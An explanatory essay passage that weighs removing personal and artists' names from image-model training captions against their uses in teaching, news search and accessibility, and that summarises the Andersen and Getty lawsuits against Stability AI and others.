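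A style is easy to restore, but the language models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted later attempts to teach them about biological threats. The difference is probably in how much the model has to learn. A generator that has seen millions of faces can already draw every kind of nose and hairline, so a new person is only a new combination of familiar parts. The same is true of a cartoonist's line and colours. A language model has to learn far more new material to gain expert knowledge of biology.

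Removing names from captions still helps prevent casual misuse. Someone who types a celebrity's name out of curiosity gets an image of a stranger, and most people will not collect photographs and train an add-on. Removing names offers much less protection against someone determined to target a particular person.

### The case for keeping names

Names have legitimate uses, though the main argument for removing them is that people can misuse them. A teacher who wants an illustration of Abraham Lincoln at Gettysburg needs a model that connects his name with his appearance. A model trained without names might draw a different bearded man in a tall hat, and pupils might not notice the mistake. An art student asking how Seurat built up a picture from dots needs a model that connects Seurat's name with his paintings.

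News archives have a similar need. An editor searching for a minister at a particular summit can use a CLIP-type model to find unlabelled photographs, but only if the model has learned the minister's name. Otherwise, the search could match only general features, such as a man in a dark suit beside a flag. A wrong match could attach the minister's name to a stranger, so an editor would still have to check the result.

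A description that omits names can leave blind people without the point of a picture. "Two men shake hands" is much less informative than the names of two presidents who had been at war. If the web page names the men in its caption or alt text, an assistant can read the names there without recognising their faces. If the page doesn't name them, the assistant needs names learned in training, and mistakes are then hardest for a blind user to catch.

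Halloway's firm could keep her name out of future datasets by changing her alt text to "staff photo", but a blind visitor would then not learn who was in the photo. It would be better if the firm kept her name in the alt text and dataset builders removed it from their copy, as Google did for Conceptual 12M.

The benefits are greatest for historical figures and people in public office, whom many users have a good reason to ask about. They are small for people like Halloway, whom hardly anyone needs a general-purpose model to recognise. A rule could therefore keep the names of the first group and delete those of the second. MetaCLIP's list of Wikipedia titles gives developers at least a rough way to tell the two groups apart, although it would also include private people who became briefly famous as victims of crime.

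Living artists are harder to classify. Their names are public, and critics and historians need them, but a prompt with an artist's name can also produce work that competes with the artist's own.

### Artists' names and captions in court

In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, a class action that began in California in January 2023, artists are suing Stability AI, Midjourney, Runway and the art-sharing site DeviantArt. According to National Law Review's *AI Copyright Infringement Suit Proceeds in California District Court*, the artists allege that Stable Diffusion let users create infringing pictures by naming an artist, for example by asking for a cartoon in the style of Sarah Andersen, one of the plaintiffs. They also objected to companies using their names to advertise this ability, and allege that Midjourney published a list of 4,700 artists whose names worked as style prompts.

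In August 2024, Judge William Orrick allowed artists' trademark-related claims against Midjourney to continue, including one over trade dress, the overall look by which customers recognise where a product comes from. IPWatchdog's *California Court Issues Mixed Order in Pivotal AI Copyright Case* (2024) reports that the judge wrote that the artists have no protection over "simple, cartoony drawings" or "gritty fantasy paintings" in themselves. But he held that the court must consider the elements of each style together with Midjourney's use of CLIP and of the artists' names. He found it plausible that customers might think the artists had endorsed the product.

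This decision addressed only whether the claims could go forward. The judge has not ruled that it is unlawful to put an artist's name in a prompt or to train on captions that contain the name. According to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026), the case continues with copyright claims against all four companies and the trademark-related claims against Midjourney. On September 28, 2026, the judge moved the summary judgment hearing, which could decide some claims without a trial, to September 29, 2027. He does not expect to grant another delay, and there is no trial date yet.

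Captions came up more directly in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* in the United Kingdom. Getty, a picture agency, claimed that Stable Diffusion could reproduce its photographs. DLA Piper (2025) explains that this claim first focused on prompts identical or similar to Getty's captions. Such prompts are a severe test of copying, but few ordinary users would type a whole agency caption.

In its judgment of November 4, 2025, the High Court did not decide whether pictures made from Getty's captions infringed copyright, because Getty had abandoned that claim. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* reports that Getty also dropped its claim about training after accepting that there was no evidence the training took place in the UK. An appeal on other parts of the case was pending in May 2026.
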